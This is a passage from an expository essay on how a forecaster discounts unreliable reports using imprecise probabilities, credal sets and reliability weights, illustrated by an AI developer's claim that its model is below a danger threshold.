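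The lower probability can never exceed r, however confident the source is. If the developer raised its claim from 0.95 to 1, the lower probability of S would rise only from 0.57 to 0.60. A regulator who required a lower probability of 0.9 could not approve the model based only on a report from a source with a weight below 0.9.

A report may reach the forecaster through more than one source. Suppose the forecaster knows the developer's 0.95 only from a news article and gives the journalist a weight of 0.9 for accurate reporting. Discounting for the journalist and the developer in turn is the same as discounting once with the product of their weights, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which gives S the interval 0.513 to 0.973. Guan and Bell show that the order makes no difference, but that discount rates can't be multiplied in the same way. The two rates here are 0.1 and 0.4, and the combined rate is 1 − 0.54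 = 0.46. Multiplying them would give 0.04, the rate for an almost perfect source.

### Discounting a quantity

Developers also report quantities, such as how much faster people work with a new tool. Suppose that a developer reports a mean speed-up of 2, meaning that people work twice as fast on average. The forecaster gives this report a weight of 0.7 and knows from other evidence that the speed-up lies between 1 (no gain) and 10. The expectation version of the rule gives

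lower end: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7

upper end: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4

The improb documentation has a smaller example. Three outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the mean is 1.7. Replacing a tenth of this opinion with ignorance puts the mean between 1.63 and 1.83.

The limits assumed for the quantity can affect the interval as much as the weight does. In the developer's case, the upper end would be 2.9 instead of 4.4 if the speed-up could not exceed 5. It would be 31.4 if the speed-up could reach 100. If the tool might also slow people down to half speed, the lower end would fall from 1.7 to 1.55. The forecaster needs independent grounds for these limits, since taking them from the developer would mean trusting part of the report in full.

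Discounting also ignores how far a value is from the reported one. If the developer reports a speed-up of exactly 2, the discounted report gives speed-ups of 2.1 and 10 the same upper probability of 0.3. Yager points out that this is often not what a user wants, because an unreliable source may still be roughly right. He suggests making the discount depend on the distance from the reported value, which requires judging how large the source's errors tend to be.

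### Quantities without a known limit

If the speed-up has no known maximum, the discounted mean has no finite upper bound. The vacuous prior contains, for every number N, a probability function that is certain the speed-up is N. Mixing that function with the report gives a mean of

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × N

The upper end is 31.4 when N is 100 and 301.4 when N is 1,000, and it grows without limit as N increases. The lower end stays at 1.7, because the speed-up still has a minimum of 1. The upper end would grow without limit even with a better source, because at a weight of 0.999 the second term is still 0.001 × N.

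Many quantities have no natural upper limit, including financial losses and the time horizons that METR estimates. Wheeler (2021) notes that the original theory of credal sets covers only bounded quantities, but that a more general theory, based on the set of bets a person would accept, extends easily to unbounded ones. This extension lets us state the problem properly, but the upper bound is still infinite as long as complete ignorance replaces the discounted part of the report.

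One remedy is to argue for a particular maximum and show how much the result depends on it. In the example, adding one unit to the maximum speed-up raises the upper end by 0.3, so readers who disagree about the maximum can work out their own figure.

The forecaster can also switch to a related bounded quantity, the share of its original time that a task now takes. This share lies between 0 and 1 if the speed-up is at least 1. If the developer reports that tasks take half as long on average, discounting the report at 0.7 gives an expected share of between 0.35 and 0.65. This range is enough for planning staff time, but it does not bound the mean speed-up, because the mean speed-up is not the inverse of the mean time share.

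A third possibility is to use the median, the value that the quantity is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Suppose the developer gives a full probability distribution for the speed-up. The median is highest when the ignorant share lies entirely above the values in question. The developer's distribution then supplies all of the 0.5 probability below the median, so the median is the point below which the developer puts 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, of its probability. The median is lowest when the ignorant share lies entirely below those values. That share then supplies 0.3 of the required 0.5 and the developer's distribution supplies the other 0.2, so the median is the point below which the developer puts 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The discounted median therefore lies between the developer's 29th and 71st percentiles, even if the mean has no upper bound. The median can be bounded in this way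 for any weight above 0.5. At a weight of 0.5 or less, ignorance makes up at least half of the mixture and can move the median arbitrarily far.

The same approach works for the probability of passing a fixed level. If the developer gives a probability of 0.2 to a speed-up above 3, discounting at 0.7 gives a range of 0.14 to 0.44, whatever the maximum speed-up is. The forecaster could also assign the remaining weight of 0.3 to something narrower than complete ignorance, but would then have to defend that choice.

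### When only a range of weights is known

A forecaster who cannot settle on a single weight for the developer might allow any weight from 0.5 to 0.7. At 0.5 the interval for S is 0.475 to 0.975, and at 0.7 it is 0.665 to 0.965. The second interval lies inside the first, so allowing for every weight in the range gives 0.475 to 0.975, the same result as using the lowest weight alone.

This holds for any report and any range. Call the lowest weight r₀, and assume that it is below 1. Take any higher weight r in the range, and any mixture r·p + (1 − r)·q that it produces. The same mixture can be written as

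r₀·p + (1 − r₀)·q′

where

q′ = [(r − r₀)·p + (1 − r)·q] / (1 − r₀)

The two coefficients in the brackets are nonnegative and add up to 1 − r₀, so q′ is a weighted average of two probability functions and hence a probability function. The vacuous prior contains every probability function, including q′. Every mixture at the higher weight is also a mixture at the lowest weight, so allowing the higher weights adds nothing to the credal set. The proof covers quantities as well as yes-or-no claims because it concerns whole probability functions.

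The proof depends on mixing the report with complete ignorance. *On the Behavior of the Robust Bayesian Combination Operator* (Karlsson, Johansson and Andler, 2009) also discounts with a range of weights, but it mixes the report with the uniform distribution, which gives every possibility the same probability. For S, this moves the developer's 0.95 towards 0.5. The result is an interval from 0.725, at a weight of 0.5, to 0.815, at a weight of 0.7, so the lowest and highest weights both affect it.

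When a forecaster discounts a report towards complete ignorance, only the lower bound on the developer's reliability affects the interval. The forecaster should therefore look for evidence that this reliability is at least some minimum, rather than arguments about how high it might be. A forecaster who refuses to rule out a weight of 0 on the report is left with the interval from 0 to 1, whatever the developer reports.

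Someone who can assign probabilities to the possible weights can use the average weight instead of the lowest. Averaging the mixtures over those probabilities gives the same result as discounting once with the average weight. If 0.5 and 0.7 are equally likely, the average is 0.6, and the interval for S is again 0.57 to 0.97.

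## What the reliability weight means

A forecaster needs to know what the developer's weight of 0.6 means in order to choose it, even though the discounting formula gives the same interval under any meaning. The weight could be the probability that the source is working properly, the share of deference the source deserves, or a score for its past accuracy. Each meaning calls for different evidence, and only the first explains why the remaining 0.4 should be assigned to ignorance.

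### The probability that a source is working

Shafer introduced discounting on intuitive grounds, and Philippe Smets later derived it from a simple model. *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework* (Mercier, Quost and Denœux, 2006) sets out the derivation. In this model, a source is either working or not. The forecaster adopts the source's opinion unchanged if it is working, and otherwise treats its report as irrelevant and has only the vacuous prior. For the developer in the running example, the steps are as follows.

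1. The forecaster puts a mass of 0.6 on "working" and 0.4 on "working or not working". Nothing goes on "not working" alone, because a lack of evidence that the developer is reliable is not evidence that it is unreliable.
2. The developer's report, which counts only if the developer is working, puts 0.95 on S and 0.05 on not-S.
3. The forecaster treats these as independent pieces of evidence and multiplies their masses.
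4. Where the developer is definitely working, its conclusions stand. S gets 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and not-S gets 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.
5. The other two products are 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. In both cases the developer may not be working, so S may be true or false whatever the report says. Both masses go to "either", which gets 0.40.

These are the masses that the discounting rule gives, so S again has the interval 0.57 to 0.97. Mercier and colleagues note that the result is the same if the forecaster assigns the 0.4 outright to "not working", since a source that is not working gives no information about S. The weight can therefore be either an exact probability or only a lower bound, which agrees with the earlier finding that only the lowest possible weight matters.

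The reliability weight concerns how a report came about, not whether it is right. For a developer, "working" might mean that competent staff ran suitable tests and that the company published what they found. A working developer still gives not-S a probability of 0.05, and one that is not working may be right by luck.

Doubt about the source can also reopen possibilities that the source excluded. In an example from Mercier and colleagues, a sensor reports that an object is either an aeroplane or a rocket, which rules out a helicopter. At a reliability weight of 0.6, the upper probability of a helicopter rises from 0 to 0.4, because a faulty sensor could have missed one.

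Step 3 of the derivation assumes that the content of a report is not evidence about whether the source is working. That assumption often fails, as a Bayesian model of unreliable witnesses shows below.

### A share of deference

The weight could instead be a source's share in a weighted average of opinions. This method, called linear pooling, multiplies each source's probability by its weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (Roussos 2020) cautiously recommends it for policymakers whose experts disagree.

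A source's share in an average depends on which other sources are included, and it is not the probability of anything. The weights in the running example, 0.6 and 0.9, add up to 1.5, so they could not be shares in one average of the two sources. The forecaster would have to rescale them to 0.4 and 0.6, and would have to cut the developer's share again if a third source appeared, even after learning nothing new about the developer. The probabilities that the sources are working need no such rescaling, because both sources can be working at once. Reading the weight as a share also doesn't explain why the rest of the weight should go to complete ignorance rather than to another opinion.

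A weight of 1 means full deference. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) states the usual principle for exact credences, which is that someone defers to an expert if their own probability for a claim, supposing the expert's is x, is also x. When the expert gives an interval instead of an exact probability, the obvious extension is to adopt the whole interval.

A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows why this extension fails. An observer knows that a coin is fair but knows nothing about an unrelated claim, A. Jack, who knows whether A is true, paints over both sides of the coin. He writes "A" on the heads side and "not-A" on the tails side if A is true, and does the reverse if A is false. Before the toss, the observer's credence in heads is 0.5. If "A" lands face up, the coin has landed heads exactly if A is true, so the credence in heads becomes as wide as the credence in A, almost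 0 to 1. The same happens if "not-A" lands face up.

After the toss the observer has more evidence, so the later self looks like an expert worth deferring to. But adopting the later interval in advance would mean giving up the probability of 0.5 for a coin known to be fair. Molinari therefore rejects the extension and defends weaker principles that let the observer defer to the later self and still keep 0.5. Even a forecaster who fully defers to an evaluator would not always have to copy the evaluator's interval.

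### A score for past accuracy

Past accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure. Tang's *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences* describes two common measures. A source is calibrated if the claims it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out true 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

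A source can do well on both measures and still deserve little weight on a particular claim. Suppose a developer has released twenty models and gave each a 0.95 probability of being below the danger threshold. Nineteen were below it. The developer is perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier score is 0.0475, far better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 0.5. But the one dangerous model was the most capable of the twenty, and the next model is more capable still. The developer gave it the same 0.95 as the others, so it has never distinguished a dangerous model from a safe one. Its good score comes from the nineteen less capable models and is a poor guide to the accuracy of its report on the new one.

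The reliability weight applies to one report. A score that summarises many past claims can be evidence about the weight if those claims resemble the present one, but it cannot replace a judgement about the report itself. The choice of score is also not neutral. Roussos argues that pooling methods rely on value judgements hidden in the choice of scoring rule. For instance, how heavily to penalise a confident mistake depends partly on how bad such mistakes are.

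### What a report reveals about its source

If the weight is the probability that a source is reliable, hearing the source's report can change it. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) model this effect in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, a reliable source says "safe" exactly when S is true. An unreliable source says "safe" with a fixed probability, a, whether or not S is true. Before the report, S and the source's reliability are independent.

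Let h be the probability of S before the report and t the probability that the source is reliable. After the source says "safe", Bayes' rule gives

probability of S = h(t + (1 − t)a) / (ht + (1 − t)a)

reliability of the source = ht / (ht + (1 − t)a)

If h = 0.5 and t = 0.6, then in 100 such cases the source is reliable in 60 and says "safe" in the 30 of those where S is true. It is unreliable in the other 40. If a = 0.5, it says "safe" in 20 of these, and S is true in 10 of the 20. Of the 50 announcements of "safe", 40 are true and 30 come from a reliable source, so the probability of S rises to 0.80 and the source's reliability stays at 0.60.

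If a = 0.9, unreliable sources say "safe" in 36 cases instead of 20. Of the 66 "safe" announcements in total, 48 are true and 30 come from a reliable source. The probability of S therefore rises only to 0.73, and the probability that the source is reliable falls to 0.45.

| Chance that an unreliable source says "safe" (a) | Probability of S after "safe" | Reliability after "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
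| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

A "safe" report lowers the probability that its source is reliable whenever a is greater than h, because an unreliable source is then more likely to say "safe" than a reliable one. An improbable claim can therefore lower that probability sharply. In one of Bovens and Hartmann's examples, the hypothesis has a prior probability h of 0.1, the instrument has a 0.26 chance of being reliable, and a is 0.5. A positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis only to about 0.16 and lowers the instrument's chance of being reliable to about 0.07.

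The model also shows which reliability belongs in the discounting formula. If the source is reliable, its "safe" makes S certain. If it is unreliable, its report carries no information and S keeps its prior probability of 0.5. With a = 0.9, the probability of S is therefore

0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.73

This is a mixture of the report and the prior, with the report weighted by the source's reliability as updated after the report. Using the earlier reliability of 0.6 would give 0.80, which is too high. The same correction applies when complete ignorance replaces the prior. A flat assertion of "safe" then gives S the interval 0.45 to 1 instead of 0.60 to 1.

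So r should be the probability that the source is working, given everything the forecaster knows, including what the source has just said. The developer's 0.6 in the running example is such a probability. If 0.6 were instead the developer's reliability before the announcement, and an unreliable developer had a 0.9 chance of making the same announcement, the weight would fall to about 0.45 and the interval for S would widen from 0.57–0.97 to 0.43–0.98.

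This correction requires values for h and a, and discounting was appealing partly because it avoided such numbers. A forecaster who cannot supply them can still judge the final reliability directly by asking how much more likely an unreliable developer was than a reliable one to make the announcement.

### Developers that would say "safe" in any case

A developer that would announce "safe" whatever its tests found has a reliability weight of 0. Its announcement does not change a forecaster's prior, whether that prior is 0.5 or the vacuous interval from 0 to 1. The announcement may well be true, and the developer may have a good record, like the one with nineteen safe models out of twenty. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, call such a source a "Yes-Man" and compare it to a short-circuited device whose output never changes.

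Usually the forecaster only suspects this. If there is a 0.6 chance that the developer reports honestly on sound tests and a 0.4 chance that it would have said "safe" regardless (a = 1), the announcement still raises S from 0.5 to 0.71, but it lowers the developer's reliability from 0.6 to 0.43.

Haenni and Hartmann's framework also includes the kind of source that discounting assumes, one whose behaviour is unknown when it isn't working, such as a sensor with unknown faults. When they combine a positive report from this source with an exact prior by Dempster's rule, the standard combination rule of Dempster-Shafer theory, the result is the same as if a faulty source always gave a positive report. With the numbers used here, the result is again 0.71, the lowest value that any choice of a would produce. In this setting, discounting is therefore as cautious about good news as the Bayesian model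 allows.

A developer's report that its model is dangerous deserves more weight than a report that it is safe. Suppose the same developer, with a reliability of 0.6 before the report and a = 0.9, announces that its model is dangerous. An unreliable developer would say so only a tenth of the time, so the developer's reliability rises to 0.88 and the probability of S falls to 0.06. The appropriate weight can therefore depend on what the developer announces, whereas in contextual discounting it depends on the true answer.

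Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive report from the same source, about a different consequence of a hypothesis, can lower the hypothesis's probability. Suppose that a safe model has a 0.3 chance of passing each of two demanding tests and a dangerous model has a 0.1 chance, with the other numbers as before. When the developer reports that its model passed the first test, the probability that the model is safe rises from 0.50 to 0.56, but when it reports a pass on the second as well, the probability drops to 0.53. Two passes are unlikely even for a safe model, so a developer that reports both is probably untrustworthy. Its reliability falls from 0.25 after the first report to 0.08 after the second.

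The model makes the simplifying assumptions that sources are either perfect or useless and that their reliability does not depend on whether S is true. In practice, a developer with a dangerous AI system may have more reason to mislead than one with a safe system, and the model does not cover deliberate lying. Even without these simplifications, a report's content is evidence about its source's reliability whenever reliable and unreliable sources would make the same announcement with different probabilities.

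### Can reliability justify an interval?

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Tang argues that reliabilists have great difficulty justifying imprecise credences. This argument is about how reliably the forecaster forms opinions, whereas r concerns the developer's reliability. But a forecaster who wants to defend a discounted interval by its track record still has to answer Tang's argument.

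Tang's main example comes from the philosopher Scott Sturgeon. A box contains many balls, and all anyone knows is that between 80% and 90% of them are red. Sturgeon holds that the credence in drawing a red ball should be the interval from 0.8 to 0.9. Tang grants this and tries to justify it with four reliabilist accounts designed for exact credences.

One account requires credences to match objective probabilities. If 85% of the balls in an urn are red, the objective probability of drawing a red one is exactly 0.85, and no interval matches it. Another account requires credences to match how often claims with the same kind of evidence are true, but this frequency is also a single number.

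Calibration has the same problem, since the share of true claims cannot equal an interval. If the share only has to fall inside the interval, a source that gives every claim the interval 0 to 1 is perfectly calibrated. This matters in practice because a forecaster passes the test if 80% of the claims it places between 0.57 and 0.97 turn out true, but would also have passed with a far wider interval.

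Accuracy scores do no better. One proposal gives an interval the Brier score of whichever end is closer to the truth. The interval 0.50 to 0.61 then beats an exact 0.6 whether the claim is true or false, and the interval 0 to 1 gets a perfect score of 0. Adding a penalty for width doesn't solve the problem. The interval 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.01 plus the penalty whether the claim is true or false, while an exact 0.5 scores 0.25. The interval therefore does better if the penalty is below 0.24 and worse if it is above, regardless of the evidence. Tang also cites Miriam Schoenfield's general result that, under plausible conditions on numerical accuracy scores, every imprecise opinion about a claim and its denial has an exact alternative that is at least as accurate either way.

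Jason Konek responds by letting the choice of interval depend on how much a person values avoiding error compared with finding the truth. Tang replies that this neglects the evidence, which was the main reason for wanting an interval.

Tang's own reply is the best one, and it changes what the interval means. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein interprets an imprecise credence as one where it is indeterminate which number in the interval is the person's credence. Tang argues that a reliabilist can justify such a credence if the relevant frequency is indeterminate over the same interval. In the box example, the evidence does not settle whether to count draws from boxes with 80%, 85% or 90% red balls, so no single frequency is the right one.

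The comparison cases must depend on a person's evidence and not on the hidden facts. Tang gives the example of a box known to contain either 20% or 85% red balls. Tom, who is 99% reliable, says that it is 20%. A credence of about 0.21 in drawing a red ball is then plainly reasonable, even if Tom happens to be wrong this time. If he is wrong, a critic who insisted on comparing only boxes with the same percentage as the actual box would have to demand a credence of 0.85.

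Tang's reply extends naturally to discounting. The forecaster's evidence is that a developer with a 0.6 chance of working has given S a probability of 0.95. If working developers are calibrated, 95% of their claims of this kind are true. Among claims by developers that are not working, let f be the share that are true. The overall share is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × f

If the evidence does not favour any value of f from 0 to 1, this share is indeterminate between 0.57 and 0.97, which is the discounted interval. The defence therefore works only if the forecaster has no evidence about f. A forecaster who knows how often such claims by unreliable developers are true has reason to use a narrower interval.

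## What should fill the gap: complete ignorance, an even split or one's own prior

The interval of 0.57 to 0.97 assumes that the forecaster has no idea how likely S is if the developer's report is worthless. If q is the probability of S in that case, the overall probability of S is 0.57 + 0.4q, and q can be anything from 0 to 1. The forecaster could instead set q at 0.5, an even split between S and its denial, or base it on their own prior. For example, a forecaster might look up ten comparable models and find that three were below the threshold, one had reached it, and nobody had properly tested the other six. This record supports a credal set that gives S a probability between 0.3 and 0.9.

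| What replaces the discarded share | Value of q | Developer's 0.95 at r = 0.6 | Evaluator's 0.60 to 0.80 at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ignorance | 0 to 1 | 0.57 to 0.97 | 0.54 to 0.82 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Forecaster's own credal set | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.69 to 0.93 | 0.57 to 0.81 |

Martin (2022), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results*, describes a spectrum on which all three choices fall. One end is a single prior, as in conventional Bayesian statistics, and the even split belongs there. The other end is the set of all priors, which represents complete ignorance because someone with no prior information cannot rule any out. The forecaster's own credal set lies in between.

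The even split narrows the evaluator's interval from a width of 0.20 to 0.18, even though the forecaster doubts the evaluator. This happens because mixing a report with an exact number multiplies the report's width by its weight, r. At r = 0.5 the interval would be 0.55 to 0.65, and at r = 0 it would shrink to exactly 0.5. If width is meant to show how much an opinion leaves open, it should grow as trust falls.

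### Dividing the outcomes differently

The even split also depends on how the forecaster lists the outcomes, so the discounted figure can change even when the forecaster has learned nothing about the model. With two outcomes, "below the threshold" and "at or above it", S gets 1/2 and the discounted figure is 0.77. If the forecaster divides the second outcome into "slightly above" and "far above", S gets 1/3 and the figure drops to 0.70. If the forecaster instead divides the first into "just below" and "far below", S covers two of the three outcomes and the figure rises to 0.84.

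Spreading probability evenly over a continuous scale doesn't solve the problem. In its fuller version, S is the claim that the model would complete fewer than half of a set of hacking tasks. An even spread over success rates from 0 to 1 gives S a probability of 0.5. Another forecaster might spread it evenly over the success rate with two attempts per task. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a rate of 50% on one attempt corresponds to 75% on two. S then gets a probability of 0.75, which makes the discounted figure 0.87.

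Philosophers have long known that an even split can give different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are described. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* gives the example of an urn of marbles whose colours are unknown. The probability of drawing a black marble is 1/2 if the outcomes are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour terms of English. DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) uses Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 unit long. The probability that a side is at most half a unit long is 1/2 if probability is spread evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if over face areas, and 1/8 if over volumes.

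The vacuous prior gives the same answer however finely the forecaster divides the outcomes, because its set always includes one function that gives S a probability of 1 and another that gives it 0. The discounted interval therefore stays at 0.57 to 0.97. Elkin adds that an even split over many outcomes doesn't look like ignorance. With a hundred outcomes, each gets a probability of 0.01, which amounts to strong disbelief in every one.

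An even split is reasonable when the situation has a real symmetry, as a fair coin does. DiGiovanni also considers splitting evenly only over the features of the world that explain the rest, which might pick out one correct division. Neither idea supports an even split between the two sides of a danger threshold, because people chose where to draw it and nothing makes the sides equally likely.

### Using one's own prior

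An informed prior narrows the developer's interval from a width of 0.40 to 0.24. It also raises the lower probability of S by 0.12, to 0.69. With the vacuous prior, the lower probability can't exceed the weight of 0.6. The added 0.12 comes from the forecaster's ten comparable models, not from the developer, so a forecaster who publishes the result should state the two parts separately.

q should be the probability of S given that the report is worthless, which can differ from the share of all models that are safe. Developers whose reports are worthless may be the ones that skip safety work, and their models may be more dangerous than average. The forecaster should also leave out of q any evidence they will add later, such as the external evaluator's results.

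Mistakes in q matter less when the source is more reliable. If the lower end of the forecaster's prior should have been 0.2 instead of 0.3, the lower probability of S falls by 0.04 at a weight of 0.6 and by 0.01 at a weight of 0.9. In a related result, Martin proves that a statistical method whose error rates hold under every prior remains reliable when partial prior information is available. The only reason to use that information is therefore to get sharper conclusions. In his tests, several standard ways of including it made the conclusions less sharp.

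### Belief inertia

The main objection to the vacuous prior is that a person who starts with it cannot learn by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds of a claim (its probability divided by the probability of its denial) by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if it is false.

Suppose a test result has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of S, which turns even odds into a probability of 0.95. A function that starts at 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of about 0.16. A function that starts at 0.99 rises to about 0.9995, so a prior interval of 0.01 to 0.99 becomes about 0.16 to 0.9995. But a function that starts at 0 stays at 0, because multiplying odds of 0 by 19 gives 0. A function that starts at 1 also stays where it is, so the interval from 0 to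 1 does not change.

| Starting interval for S | Lower end after one such result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.986 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.019 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the two extreme functions does not help, because for any finite amount of evidence, some function in the set starts close enough to 0 to stay near it. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million raises a probability of one in a hundred million to only about 1%. The forecaster therefore has to exclude a range of values near 0 and 1 before seeing any evidence, and the table shows how much the result depends on where that range ends.

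The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of imprecise credences, accepts inertia in special cases such as a coin of unknown bias. Vallinder argues that Joyce cannot limit inertia to such cases. If a credal set must include every probability function compatible with the evidence, a person with no evidence must start with almost every function, and inertia affects almost all of that person's later beliefs. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that because of inertia, a person's opinion can depend on whether they became aware of a possibility before or after getting the evidence.

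Defenders have proposed several ways to avoid inertia. Elkin would let a completely ignorant person discard the probability functions that new evidence makes implausible and add plausible ones. If someone with a vacuous prior learns that a coin is fair, for example, 0.5 replaces the whole range. He admits that he has no precise general rule for choosing the new set. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, places conditions on the credal set as a whole instead of on each function separately. Peden, in *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, finds that the philosopher Henry Kyburg's system, in which Bayesian updating is only a special case, avoids inertia in very broad circumstances.

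### Updating after discounting

Discounting avoids inertia because it does not apply Bayes' rule to the vacuous prior. The developer started from its own prior, learned from its own tests and arrived at 0.95. The forecaster gives this probability a weight of 0.6 and assigns the remaining 0.4 to complete ignorance. If the forecaster instead started with the vacuous prior for S and treated the announcement as evidence, the interval would still be 0 to 1.

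Inertia can return if the forecaster later updates the discounted opinion. Suppose the model passes a new test that every safe model passes but a dangerous model passes only one time in 19. If every function in the credal set uses these two rates, learning works normally, and the interval for S moves from 0.57–0.97 to 0.96–0.998.

Complete ignorance, however, extends to the test as well as to S. The vacuous prior includes a function that is certain the model is dangerous and will pass anyway. If the forecaster lets such functions into the mixture, the same result raises the lower probability of S only from 0.57 to 0.59. In general, let p be the source's probability function and E the new evidence. Updating the whole discounted set gives the same interval as updating p alone and then discounting it at the smaller weight

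r × p(E) / (r × p(E) + 1 − r)

In this example p(E) is about 0.95, so the weight falls only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.59. It falls much further as evidence accumulates, because any detailed set of results is improbable in advance. If ten results arrive and the developer's function gave each an even chance, their joint probability was 1 in 1,024. The weight then drops to about 0.0015, which returns the forecaster to almost complete ignorance, whichever way the results point. This happens because the vacuous prior always contains functions that gave the observed results probability 1, and each result favours those functions.

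To avoid this, the forecaster can first update the developer's function on the new results and then discount it once, at the full weight of 0.6. This prevents the collapse, but the lower probability of S still can't exceed 0.6. Independent evidence of how often safe and dangerous models pass the test allows a better approach, because it justifies using the same pass rates for every function.

Flat assertions cause a problem even when the test rates are fixed. If a developer declares S certain, discounting its report gives an interval of 0.6 to 1. Strong evidence against S can then pull the lower end towards 0, but the upper end stays at 1 unless the evidence disproves S.

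### Reports of very small risks

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, and the forecaster gives the report a weight of 0.99. With the vacuous prior, the upper probability of the catastrophe is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%, ten thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the forecaster's doubt about the report. A reported risk of one in a billion would give practically the same upper probability.

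| Reliability weight | Upper probability if the reported risk is 1 in a million | Upper probability if the reported risk is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.999999 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in a million |

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analyse the same problem with exact probabilities. They point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, they use

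P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

This is the mixture used in discounting, with P(A) as the reliability weight. Discounting lets the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument range from 0 to 1, whereas Ord and colleagues estimate it. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million. The vacuous prior would give an interval from about one in a billion to one in a thousand.

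Reliability weights above 0.999 are hard to defend for a single scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In their other example, a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the total chance of error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the reported risk. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected analysis still found a very low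 risk.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the risk than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. This answers the common objection that doubt could as easily do either. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist had mentioned in a talk that the probability of disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure is far smaller than the chance that the estimate is wrong, so it is no more reassuring than one in a billion would be.

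The vacuous prior can make such risks impossible to accept. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues consider a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, with 6.5 billion lives at stake. If the safety argument had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They think nobody could claim this without a substantive argument. Complete ignorance allows the chance to be as high as 100%, which puts the upper bound at 650,000 expected deaths. A regulator who went by that bound would have to reject the collider.

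Critics say this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel out. A forecaster with the vacuous prior cannot give this reply, because complete ignorance never treats two open possibilities as equally likely. An even split does worse, since it turns the one-in-a-million report into an exact risk of about 0.5%. For rare catastrophes, the vacuous prior only measures how much risk the report does not rule out, but estimating the risk requires an informed q.

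A second, independent argument for the same conclusion also helps. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, notes that claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are very far from tiny. But the upper bound can depend mainly on reliability for larger risks too. The developer in the running example reports a 5% risk that its model has reached the threshold. Discounting turns this into an interval of 3% to 43%, and 40 of the upper bound's 43 points come from ignorance. The report has little influence on the upper bound whenever the reported risk is much smaller than 1 − r.

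### Whether evidence can require an imprecise credence

Using either the vacuous prior or the forecaster's own interval assumes that a reasonable opinion can lack an exact value. Philosophers who think some evidence requires such an opinion usually argue that any exact value would be arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why someone should give four degrees of global warming by 2080 a probability of 0.75 rather than 0.75001.

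Elkin defends the vacuous prior, the extreme case that represents complete ignorance, against the philosopher John Norton. Norton holds that someone completely ignorant must treat a claim and its denial alike, and that neither single probabilities nor sets of them represent this properly. Elkin replies that the vacuous prior does treat them alike, since it gives both the same interval. It also gives "A or not-A", which is certainly true, a probability of 1, while Norton would assign it a neutral value, as he would "A" and "not-A".

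Elkin's practical argument uses an urn of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone who splits the probability evenly would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next ball drawn is red, and would regret buying it after learning that only five balls were red. This argument is weaker, because the ticket would have been a bargain at the same price if 95 balls had been red.

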